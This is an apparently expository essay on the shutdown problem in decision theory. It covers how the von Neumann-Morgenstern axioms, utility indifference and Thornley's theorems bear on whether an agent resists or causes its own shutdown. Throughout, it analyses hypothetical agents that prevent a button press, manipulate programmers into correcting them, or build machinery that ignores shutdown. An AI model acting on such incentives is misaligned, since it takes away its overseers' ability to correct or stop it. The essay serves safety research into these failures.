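# The shutdown problem and the axioms of rational preference: which assumptions the impossibility theorems need

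## The shutdown problem and the axioms of coherent preference

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and (3) otherwise pursues goals competently. This three-part wording comes from Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024), a paper in decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they should. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues posed the problem earlier, in *Corrigibility* (2015), as a small test case for a larger question about machines that accept correction.

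The shutdown problem does not arise for most software. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could turn it off and could not stop them anyway, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. The problem can arise for an agent that knows about its off-switch, can interfere with it and has a goal. Shutdown would get in the way of a great many goals, and an agent with any of those goals has a reason to resist it. This reasoning applies to any machine that acts as if it knows and wants things, whether or not it really does.

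Condition (3) rules out trivial solutions, such as a program that sits idle until someone switches it off, which satisfies (1) and (2). Condition (2) is more contentious, because it forbids the agent to cause its own shutdown as well as to resist it. Soares and colleagues forbid causing shutdown because an agent that would gain from having its button pressed might deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this ban, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it. He also replaces the button with shutdown requests in general and limits the problem to specified circumstances. The theorems about shutdown mostly concern the stricter, button-based version.

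Corrigibility is the wider property, and Soares and colleagues define it in four parts. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other agents. The shutdown problem covers only part of this. An agent could meet all three of Thornley's conditions and still resist every attempt to edit its goals, or lie to its programmers about everything except the button. Even for the button alone, Soares and colleagues listed more requirements than Thornley, since they also required the agent to build only successors that obey shutdown commands. They chose the button because it is simple enough to model exactly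 and because shutdown is the bluntest form of correction, not because they expected engineers to put literal buttons on advanced systems.

### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

Several theorems suggest that an agent with coherent preferences will tend to violate condition (2). "Coherent" here means that the preferences satisfy a few formal conditions, which require a set of objects for the agent to have preferences over.

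In Thornley's framework, time moves in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action, and together these determine the probability of each possible next state. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, so an earlier shutdown makes it shorter. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, with probabilities that reflect the agent's own beliefs. For example, a robot that wrongly believes its shutdown button is broken faces a lottery with no chance of a button-induced shutdown. A single trajectory counts as a lottery that assigns it probability 1. The framework resembles the Markov decision processes of reinforcement learning, but it has no reward function because it describes an agent whose training is over.

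The basic relation is weak preference. The agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. For any two lotteries, there are four possibilities.

| Weakly prefers X to Y? | Weakly prefers Y to X? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y |
| yes | yes | indifference |
| no | no | preferential gap |

From here on, "prefers" without a qualifier means "strictly prefers". An agent that lacks a preference between two options may therefore be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap.

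If the agent believes that action x would give it lottery X and action y would give it lottery Y, it weakly prefers x to y exactly when it weakly prefers X to Y. Thornley also assumes that the agent never chooses an action if it strictly prefers another available one. The framework doesn't specify what the agent chooses when it lacks a preference.

### The four axioms and the representation theorem

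In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified the conditions under which an agent's preferences between lotteries amount to maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four such conditions and is the source of most of the examples below.

An agent satisfies Completeness if, for any two lotteries, it weakly prefers at least one to the other, so the bottom row of the table is always empty. Someone who cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty violates it. Whether this is a fault depends on what a preference is. For economists who identify preference with choice, Completeness holds automatically, since the agent must choose something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, and many of them think rationality doesn't require a judgment about every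 pair of options. The usual fallback is the weaker requirement that it be possible to fill in the missing judgments without violating any other requirement.

Transitivity holds if an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. A car buyer can violate it by comparing the first car with the second on speed, the second with the third on safety, and the first with the third on looks. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that such patterns can be reasonable. John Broome answers that transitivity is part of what "better than" means.

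An agent satisfies Independence if, for every Z and every p above 0, it weakly prefers X to Y exactly when it weakly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, where pX + (1 − p)Z is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The best-known violation is due to the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Replacing a 66 percent chance of $2,400 with a 66 percent chance of nothing in both options leaves a choice between a 34 percent chance of $2,400 and a 33 percent chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the larger prize. This switch violates Independence because the only part that changed was common to both options. Some defenders of the switch appeal to regret, arguing that ending up with nothing hurts more when one could have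 had $2,400 for certain.

Continuity excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. If an agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there must be some probability p at which it is indifferent between Y and the mixture pX + (1 − p)Z. Someone who would not accept any risk of death, however small, for ten dollars violates Continuity. Many people describe themselves this way, but they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. Scales of value with such infinite gaps are called non-Archimedean, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends them for AI systems, along with violations of Completeness.

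The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects the four axioms to numbers. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. The agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that assigns a real number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L has at least as high an expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery that yields outcomes o₁, o₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

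EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If u works, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

In the proof, Completeness and Transitivity order the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity then gives every outcome a number. Suppose a traveler ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. Independence implies that replacing each prize in a lottery with the mixture of best and worst outcomes that the agent finds equally good doesn't change the lottery's place in the ranking. Every lottery is therefore equally as good as one that gives some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and Independence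 also implies that the agent prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

The theorem holds in both directions, so an agent that violates any of the axioms has no utility function whose expectation it maximizes. Results about expected-utility maximizers therefore do not apply to it as stated. The theorem is also no reason to expect that a capable agent will satisfy the axioms. People who expect this usually rely on money pumps, sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own preferences, and those arguments need further assumptions.

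### How to tell indifference from a preferential gap

An indifferent agent and an agent with a preferential gap can behave the same way in a single choice, but a small improvement to one option distinguishes them. Suppose a person has no preference between an apple and an orange, and someone adds a penny to the apple. If the person was indifferent, they now prefer the apple. If the two fruits had seemed too different to compare, they probably still have no preference. Any improvement or worsening of either option, however slight, turns indifference into a preference, whereas a preferential gap remains after at least some of these changes.

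Gustafsson (2022) stipulates this difference in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the source of the fruit example, and he has a good reason to. If we relabel all of an expected utility maximizer's indifferences as preferential gaps, it violates Completeness on paper, but nothing about it changes in practice. So unless gaps respond to improvements differently from indifference, Completeness has no practical content and dropping it gains nothing.

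The test also assumes Transitivity. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. The drinker is indifferent between one lump and two. Adding two lumps to the one-lump cup improves it, but the drinker still has no preference between it and the two-lump cup. Because the indifference survives an improvement, the test wrongly classifies it as a gap. If an agent's preferences are transitive, its indifference cannot survive an improvement.

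### Other options, later choices and the past

Speaking of "the" preference between X and Y assumes a condition that is not among von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Thornley calls it Option Set Independence, and Thorstad calls it Menu-Independence. It says that if an agent weakly prefers X to Y when choosing from one set of available lotteries, it weakly prefers X to Y whatever else is available. Gustafsson discusses a person who thinks it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering. Such a person might violate this condition by preferring home to a trip to Rome when those are the only options, but preferring Rome to home when a climbing trip is also available.

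This violation disappears if the outcomes are described more finely, so that "home" and "home, out of cowardice" become different options. Violations of the other axioms can be removed in the same way. But if every redescription is allowed, the axioms rule out no pattern of choice. Gustafsson avoids this by distinguishing two outcomes only where a rational agent may care about the difference. This is less of a problem for the shutdown theorems, because their outcomes are defined in advance as trajectories.

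All the conditions so far apply to preferences at a single moment. Dynamic consistency refers to a family of conditions that link an agent's plans to its later choices, and two of them need to be distinguished.

One of the conditions is foresight. An agent that reasons by backward induction predicts what it would choose later and takes those predictions into account now. For example, someone might leave a box of chocolates shut because they know they would finish it by evening if they opened it. An agent can lack foresight by being myopic, treating each choice as the only one it will ever make, or by being naive in Gustafsson's sense, starting on the most attractive plan without asking whether it will stick to it. Thornley's version of the condition requires only that the agent think at least one step ahead.

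Ignoring the past is a separate requirement from foresight. Under Gustafsson's principle of Decision-Tree Separability, whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach, so its earlier options and plans don't matter. Resolute choice means making a plan and sticking to it even where the agent's present preferences would permit leaving it. This violates Decision-Tree Separability but not foresight, because a resolute agent can predict that it will keep to its plan. Thornley notes that his backward-induction condition does not make the agent ignore its past, because the lotteries are over whole trajectories, which include everything the agent has already done.

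### What a theorem about shutdown rules out

Each of these conditions has critics. Thorstad cites Ken Binmore against backward induction, Lara Buchak against Independence, Temkin against Transitivity and Amartya Sen against Option Set Independence. Most of that debate is about what rationality demands of people, so it does less to settle questions about artificial agents. An engineer may build an agent that violates a requirement of rationality, if the agent stays useful, and competent agents might all end up satisfying a condition that rationality does not demand. Thornley uses the term "constructive decision theory" for the study of how we want artificial agents to choose and how to make them choose that way.

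For that purpose, the theorems are most useful in contrapositive form. If every agent that satisfies certain conditions tries to manipulate its shutdown button, then an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of those conditions. Thornley notes that nobody should therefore be more confident that an agent will leave its button alone than that it violates at least one of the conditions.

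This makes it important to know which assumptions a proof uses. A theorem about expected-utility maximizers assumes all four axioms, through the representation theorem. It therefore does not cover an agent that violates Continuity, but another proof might reach the same conclusion without that axiom. Thornley's theorems extend to agents that do not maximize expected utility. For each condition a proof needs, he asks whether engineers could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. On a first look, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

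## Early results that assume an expected-utility maximizer

Soares and colleagues assumed an agent that maximizes expected utility and looked for a utility function that would keep it from interfering with its shutdown button. In their three-timestep model, the agent takes an action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a final action. The utility function N, for normal operation, is the programmers' first attempt to write down their own goals. They want a button because they don't fully trust N. The utility function S ranks shutting down above every other final action. The agent's utility function U equals N if the button stays unpressed and S if someone presses it.

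This agent does shut down after the button is pressed. The difficulty arises at its first action, when it can still influence whether the button is pressed. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so S alone could give shutdown any value. Once S and N are parts of the same function, the agent compares their values, and the choice of zero and unit for each affects what it does.

### Why unequal values lead to manipulation

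Suppose the agent expects normal operation to be worth 10 and shutdown to be worth 4. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 1/2. It could try to prevent the press, which lowers the chance to 1/10, or try to cause it, which raises the chance to 9/10. Either attempt takes effort that reduces the value of normal operation by 1. In the last column of the table, the two values are swapped, so normal operation is worth 4 and shutdown is worth 10.

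| First action | Chance of a press | Expected utility: operation 10, shutdown 4 | Expected utility: operation 4, shutdown 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Try to prevent the press | 0.1 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Try to cause the press | 0.9 | 4.5 | 9.3 |

In the first case, preventing the press gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent interferes even though interference is costly. In the second case, it tries to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If an action lowers the chance of a press at some cost in N, the agent prefers it to leaving the button alone whenever the value of shutdown is low enough. If an action raises the chance at some cost, the agent prefers it whenever the value of shutdown is high enough.

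If we keep normal operation at 10 in the example, these thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25. A shutdown worth anything in between gives the agent no reason to take either action. The safe range depends on how much utility the agent loses through the effort of manipulation. If it loses c instead of 1, the range runs from 10 − 2.25c to 10 + 0.25c, and it shrinks to the single value 10 as c approaches 0. A capable agent would probably find methods that take little effort, so the values of shutdown and normal operation must match almost exactly.

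Setting the value of shutdown at 10 when building the agent works only until the agent's prospects change. The agent has a reason to prevent the button press if it wins a lottery and now expects 25 from normal operation, and a reason to cause the press if its plans go badly and it expects only 2.

### Armstrong's correcting term

Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors of the 2015 paper, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the value of shutdown as the agent's prospects change. In the three-step model, it adds a term f(a) to S, where a is the agent's first action:

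f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

E[N | no press, a] is the expected value of N if the agent takes action a and nobody presses the button, and the other expectation works the same way. The correcting term therefore pays the agent what it would have expected from normal operation and takes away what it expects from shutdown. The expected value of U after a press is now

E[S | press, a] + f(a) = E[N | no press, a]

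which is also its expected value without a press. With values of 10 and 4 the correction is 6, and shutdown is worth 10. After the lottery win the correction is 21, and shutdown is worth 25.

Since the two cases always have the same value, the chance of a press doesn't affect the agent's expected utility. In the example, leaving the button alone is worth 10, whereas trying to prevent or cause the press is worth 9, because the effort lowers the value of both cases. The agent won't give up any value, however small, just to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because its final action can no longer affect f(a), so it picks the action with the highest value under S.

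Thornley points out that an agent with this correcting term violates Option Set Independence. In a simplified case, suppose the agent can either press its own button or carry out a modest project worth 8. The correction raises the value of shutdown to 8, so the agent is indifferent. If an ambitious project worth 10 is also available, the correction raises the value of shutdown to 10, and the agent strictly prefers shutdown to the modest project. The agent's ranking of these two options changes only because a third was added. This dependence on the other available options also keeps the agent indifferent when its prospects change.

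### Where the correction fails

Utility indifference is meant to remove the agent's incentive to touch the button. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, also requires that the agent want to preserve the switch and its effect, even if it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues show that their version of utility indifference fails this second requirement completely.

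In their example, an agent runs a construction project and writes software to control the heavy machinery. Software that ignores shutdown commands is worth 10 in normal operation, and software that obeys them is worth 9.99 because it takes slightly longer to write. If someone presses the shutdown button, the disobedient machinery causes a disaster worth −1,000 according to S, whereas the obedient machinery is worth 4. The correction for the disobedient software is 1,010, which brings its value after a press back up to 10. The correction for the obedient software is 5.99, which brings its value to 9.99. The agent therefore writes the disobedient software, and would do so however small the time saved or large the disaster.

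The same property that stops the agent from manipulating its button causes this failure. Before the press, the agent acts exactly like an N-maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button, and such an agent has no reason to devote any resources to shutdown. The paper therefore finds a tension between its requirements that the agent build only obedient successors and that it otherwise maximize N. Armstrong's original version avoids this failure, but it still gives agents a reason to act as if they had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers another version, in which shutting down earns the utility the system would expect once it has reached the point where the button can stop it. According to that paper, such a system may still avoid reaching that point or turn itself into an agent without a button.

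The other main failure involves what David Lewis called managing the news. Suppose N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected value of N given no press would be 10. The correction gives the pressed case the same value, which raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if committing to press the button after tails could prevent tails.

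Using a robot arm and a coin is harmless, but an agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button might commit to destructive acts whenever an event that N ranks low occurs, so that the programmers press the button. If the programmers would shut the agent down after an event that N ranks highly, the agent also has a reason to change the programmers. Soares and colleagues thought that computing the correction with counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities might remove these incentives. They were less hopeful about solving the problem of disobedient machinery.

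The coin example also shows that the agent violates Independence. If the coin is certain to land tails, the agent is indifferent between leaving the button alone and pressing it with probability 1/2, since both are worth 0. With a fair coin, leaving the button alone is worth 5, while pressing it with probability 1/2 after tails is worth about 6.7, because two thirds of the unpressed cases are now heads. The two options differ only in what happens after tails, where the agent was indifferent, yet it now prefers pressing with probability 1/2. The agent maximizes the expectation of U, but U changes with the probabilities, and no fixed utility function gives the same ranking of lotteries. The paper's attempt to repair an expected-utility maximizer therefore produces an agent that is no longer one in the usual sense.

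Even if the two functions could be combined perfectly, S would still be difficult to write. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machinery at once, but dismantling the building safely might require parts of the agent to keep running for days. The paper offers no solution. It suggests that one may require abandoning utility maximization but doesn't say what would replace it. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still described constructing goals that give no incentive to resist shutdown as an open problem.

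### Accepting a new goal

The philosopher Simon Goldstein criticizes utility indifference as piecemeal because it addresses only one kind of correction, shutdown. He considers an agent that has made 500 paperclips and will make 500 more if it keeps its current goal. If it lets people change its goal, it will make 500 staples instead. Its present utility function counts only paperclips, so keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and changing it is worth 500. Goldstein's alternative is to average the agent's present and future utility functions. If the new function assigns 10 to each staple, changing is worth (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750, and the agent accepts the change. But averaging replaces the incentive to prevent correction with an incentive to cause it, as in the table above. The agent now has a reason to manipulate people into giving it goals that are easy to score highly on, and Goldstein proposes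 penalties to counter this.

The AI researcher Alex Turner asked whether any fixed goal could avoid both incentives. He was responding to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another author of the 2015 paper, that corrigibility is "anti-natural". In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, written under the name TurnTrout, he described an agent that plans over ten timesteps and receives a reward only for the state it is in at the end. There are three locations, A, B and C, and the agent starts in B. At the first step, people will correct it unless it chooses an action called "disable". If they correct it, it must follow a new policy (a rule for what to do in each state) that takes it to A, whatever it would otherwise have done. If it disables the correction, it can move freely and finish in any of the three locations.

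Turner calls an agent weakly corrigible to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies allows the correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do. Suppose first that the reward can depend on whether the agent has been corrected. There are then four endings: A after correction, or A, B or C without it. The agent is strictly corrigible only if "A after correction" has the highest reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the endings in 24 ways, and "A after correction" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, or 1/4.

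If the reward depends only on the location, three endings remain, and A has the highest of three different rewards in 1/3 of the assignments. Even in those cases the agent is only weakly corrigible, because it would earn the same reward by disabling the correction and walking to A on its own. With n locations, the two shares are 1/(n + 1) and 1/n, so the share of rewards that favor correction shrinks as an uncorrected agent can reach more locations. Ties can change these numbers. If all rewards are equal, every policy is optimal and the agent is weakly corrigible to anything.

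The shares apply to a single correction that people have fixed in advance. If the correction depends on the state of the world, the agent may be able to bring about the correction it wants. When the available corrections are more varied, one of them is more likely to suit the agent's original goal. The agent then has less incentive to resist correction, but more incentive to manipulate people into choosing the one that suits it.

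People who want to correct an agent usually don't know in advance what correction they will need. Turner therefore asked when the agent is weakly corrigible to all three corrections, to A, to B and to C. Suppose again that only the final location counts, and write R(A) for the reward of ending in A. If people are about to send the agent to C, allowing this is optimal only if

R(C) ≥ max(R(A), R(B), R(C))

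since an agent that disables the correction can reach any of the three. The corrections to A and B require the same of R(A) and R(B). Each reward must be at least as high as the other two, so all three are equal. The agent accepts every correction only if it gains nothing by ending in one location rather than another. Strict corrigibility is impossible, because the agent can always disable the correction to C and go to C anyway.

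A commenter on Turner's post gave an intuitive version of the argument, in which an agent goes left or right along a hallway depending on the position of a switch. Someone who flips the switch back and forth can make the agent pass the same spot repeatedly. An agent that always moves toward states it values more could not do this, because it would have to keep reaching states it values more and still return to where it started. If the position of the switch counts as part of the state, the agent never returns to exactly the same state on the way, and the argument no longer works as it stands.

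The same change makes strict corrigibility possible in Turner's environment. If every ending after correction has a higher reward than every ending without it, the agent accepts all three corrections. But if people would by default leave the agent alone and it could manipulate them into correcting it, it would do so. Another commenter proposed a version of Armstrong's method for this environment, which gives the agent extra reward at the moment of correction to make up for the reward it loses. Turner replied that manipulation would still be one of the optimal policies, so the agent would not be strictly corrigible.

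One could also penalize the "disable" action directly. Turner allows that this might be possible with rewards summed over all ten steps, but calls it a hacky prohibition. Soares and colleagues object to such penalties more generally, because an agent that wants to deceive its programmers and is penalized for deception has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition of deception does not cover.

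In May 2023 Turner added a note calling his post correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. The post treats a reward function as the agent's goal and assumes that the agent behaves optimally. In actual reinforcement learning, he wrote, rewards mainly update the network, and the resulting policies are not optimal. His follow-up work with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the assumption of optimality and covers decision procedures ranging from optimal to random. The note limits what we can infer from Turner's result about trained systems, but the proof still applies to agents with the preferences it describes, however they acquired them.

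### Which axioms Turner's proof needs

The title of Turner's post suggests a conflict with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and his agent satisfies all four of them because it maximizes expected reward. The proof requires much less of the agent, only that it never takes an option when a preferred one is available. Suppose only the final location counts and the agent strictly prefers A to C. When people are about to send it to C, it can disable the correction and go to A, so it will not accept the correction. The same reasoning applies to every pair of locations, so an agent for which accepting every correction is permissible has no strict preference between any two of them.

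This argument does not use Completeness. If the agent's preferences are complete, its lack of preference between the locations is indifference, which a constant reward represents; if they are incomplete, it may have preferential gaps between the locations instead. Either way, it has no reason to choose one location over another. The argument also doesn't use Transitivity, because it applies to each pair separately, or Independence and Continuity, because the agent's choice of policy determines the ending with certainty.

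The proof relies on a version of Option Set Independence, which requires the agent's preference between A and C to stay the same whichever correction people are about to make. Turner also discusses attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve various goals, compared with what would happen if it did nothing. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, preventing the shutdown is a large change, and the penalty discourages it. The value of an ending then depends on what would otherwise have happened, much as it does under Armstrong's correcting term, so the agent lacks the fixed ranking of locations that the proof requires. Turner found that the method helps only in a narrow range of situations and did not regard it as a solution.

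Another assumption is that the agent chooses a whole policy at the start. An agent that chooses step by step would disable the correction to C only if it predicted that it would then go to a location it prefers to C. That is less certain if its preferences are incomplete. The agent might prefer A to C but not B to C, and if it also has a preferential gap between A and B, it could end up in B.

The strongest assumption is that only the final location counts. If having been corrected is part of the outcome, the possible outcomes are A, B and C, each with or without correction. Suppose the agent ranks A above B and B above C within each group, and has a preferential gap between every corrected outcome and every uncorrected one. When people are about to send it to C, it has no preference between accepting this and disabling the correction to reach A. Accepting every correction is therefore permissible,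 and the agent still has preferences that can guide its work when nobody corrects it. These preferences violate Completeness but not Transitivity, since no chain of preferences leads from one group to the other.

An agent with complete and transitive preferences cannot combine these features. To accept correction to C when it could reach A, the agent must weakly prefer C with correction to A without correction. It also prefers A without correction to C without correction. By transitivity, it prefers C with correction to C without correction, so it has a reason to get itself corrected whenever C is the best it can otherwise reach. This is the manipulation problem again. Preferential gaps remove it because the agent no longer weakly prefers C with correction to A without correction.

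But they make correction only permissible. The agent's preferences do not rule out disabling the correction, so the agent is weakly but not strictly corrigible in Turner's sense. Whether it accepts correction depends on how it chooses between options when it lacks a preference.

### Counting the goals that fit the training

Turner's 1/4 and 1/3 are shares of reward functions, not probabilities. Predicting an agent's behavior from them requires knowing how likely the agent is to learn each function. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. During training, the agent visits some states and never sees others. Many reward functions would lead to optimal behavior in the visited states but differ everywhere else. As a simplification, they assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of these functions.

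In Thorstad's account of the argument, the trained agent then reaches a new state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to unfamiliar states. At least one of these unfamiliar states is recurrent, meaning that some policy always brings the agent back to it eventually. For any reward function that makes shutdown optimal, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurrent state gives a second reward function. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, shutdown is not optimal under this second function, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly by returning to the recurrent state. Training never reached either state, so the two functions fit the training equally well, and by assumption the agent is equally likely to learn them. The chance that it favors shutdown is therefore at most one half. With more recurrent states, each function that favors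 shutdown has more counterparts that favor staying on, so the chance can be made as low as one likes.

Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has never come across an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and listing more things they could do with it barely changes the chance that they will walk away. Current AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honor shutdown requests in familiar situations may honor them in a new one. Thorstad accepts that generalization is imperfect and that training may include too few shutdown requests, but the theorem gives no evidence of either.

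This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Krakovna and Kramar model an agent that maximizes expected discounted reward, so their theorem assumes all four axioms. But the low probability of shutdown comes from an assumption about training that none of the axioms supports. Generalization need not favor shutdown either. An agent trained to finish its tasks despite obstacles might treat a shutdown request in a new situation as another obstacle. Whether an agent learns to accept shutdown or avoid it is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting reward functions.

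The objection also applies to reading Turner's 1/4 and 1/3 as the chance that an agent will accept correction. It does not affect his proof about accepting every correction, which does not depend on how likely any goal is. If only the final location counts, any strict preference between two locations gives the agent a reason to refuse some correction.

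## From a preference about shutdown to action on the button

An agent can prefer that its shutdown button stay unpressed without trying to prevent the press, just as a football fan can want her team to win without being willing to bribe the referee. But according to Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that satisfies six conditions will try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed. Unlike the results of Soares and colleagues, the theorem doesn't assume a utility function.

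### The shutdown-influencing state

The theorem concerns a situation that Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state. The agent has three actions, and each comes with a probability that someone presses the button at the next timestep:

- Leave: the agent does not interfere, and people have full control of the button. The probability of a press is g.
- Prevent: the agent tries to prevent the press. The probability is f, which is lower than g.
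- Cause: the agent tries to cause the press. The probability is h, which is higher than g.

These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so g is its estimate of what people will decide if it lets them. If the agent thinks it cannot affect the button, the three probabilities are equal and the theorem does not apply. But the theorem applies even if manipulation works poorly, for example if Prevent lowers the chance of a press by one in a million.

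Only two states can follow the agent's action: either someone presses the button and the agent shuts down immediately, or nobody does and it keeps running. The action affects how likely each state is, but not what happens afterwards in either. Manipulation therefore takes no time or resources and has no side effects. This assumption is unrealistic, but it separates manipulation from ordinary good conduct. A household robot that cooks well also makes people less likely to switch it off, and people don't want it to cook badly to keep that chance constant. Since cooking changes more than the chance of a press, the robot's choice of how to cook falls outside the theorem.

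Suppose f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent values continued operation at 10 and shutdown at 4. This is the earlier example with the cost of manipulation removed. Write U for the lottery the agent faces if the button stays unpressed and P for the one it faces after a press. (U no longer stands for a utility function.)

| Action | Chance of a press | Lottery | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
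| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.9U + 0.1P | 9.4 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5U + 0.5P | 7 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.1U + 0.9P | 4.6 |

The ranking doesn't depend on the last column. All three lotteries have the same two prizes and differ only in how likely each prize is. If the agent prefers U to P, and prefers a higher chance of U to a lower one, it ranks Prevent first and Cause last. This is true whether the prizes are worth 10 and 4, worth 10 and 9.99, or have no numerical value. Without the numbers, we can't tell how much effort the agent would put into preventing the press, but in this state preventing it takes no effort.

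### The six conditions

The short argument treats U and P as the same prizes whatever the agent does. In Thornley's framework they are not quite the same, because a trajectory includes the agent's own actions. Shutting down after Leave and shutting down after Prevent are different trajectories. There are therefore six lotteries to compare: U(Prevent), U(Leave) and U(Cause) if the button stays unpressed, and P(Prevent), P(Leave) and P(Cause) after a press. The full proof has to connect them, which is why it needs six conditions:

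1. Option Set Independence, in the same sense as before: the other available lotteries make no difference to a preference.
2. Backward Induction: for each action it could take now and each state that could follow, the agent predicts which lottery it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next timestep. It uses these predictions to determine the lottery that each action gives.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in the actions it chose in shutdown-influencing states.
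4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: the agent is indifferent between lotteries that differ only in how they divide probability between parts it is indifferent between.
5. Transitivity, also in the same sense as before.
6. Better Chances: whenever p is greater than q, the agent prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y if it prefers X to Y, and only then. This holds for every pair of lotteries.

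In Backward Induction, "get without choosing" covers the pressed state, where the agent shuts down and has no choices left.

Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation allows the agent to care a great deal about whether someone presses the button, but requires it not to care intrinsically about whether it tried to influence that. The football fan would violate a similar condition about referees, since she would rather win without bribery.

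Under the fourth condition, for example, an agent that is indifferent between X and Y must also be indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z, because these lotteries differ only in how they divide probability between X and Y. An agent would violate Better Chances if it preferred discovering five facts to discovering four, but did not prefer a 90 percent chance of discovering five to a 50 percent chance, with four discovered otherwise in both cases.

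The proof also relies on the framework's rule that an agent never takes an action if it strictly prefers another available one.

### The proof

Thornley first proves that the agent is indifferent between the three pressed lotteries and between the three unpressed ones. By the definition of the state, P(Prevent) and P(Leave) give the same probabilities to trajectories that differ only in the agent's first action. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes the agent indifferent between each trajectory and its counterpart. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries extends this indifference from trajectories to lotteries. The same reasoning covers P(Cause) and the unpressed lotteries.

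It also covers mixtures. With the numbers above, the agent is indifferent between

0.9U(Prevent) + 0.1P(Prevent) and 0.9U(Leave) + 0.1P(Leave).

Prevent gives the lottery on the left. In the lottery on the right, the agent leaves the button alone, yet the chance of a press is still only 0.1. No available action gives this lottery, but the proof needs it as an intermediate step. Option Set Independence matters here because it makes the agent's preferences about a lottery it cannot choose consistent with its preferences among those it can.

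The second lemma is that any preference between an unpressed lottery and its pressed counterpart holds for all three pairs. Suppose the agent prefers U(Prevent) to P(Prevent). Since it is indifferent between U(Leave) and U(Prevent), and between P(Prevent) and P(Leave), Transitivity implies that it prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave). Indifference carries over from one pair to the others in the same way. A preferential gap also carries over, because if any pair had a preference or an indifference instead, every pair would.

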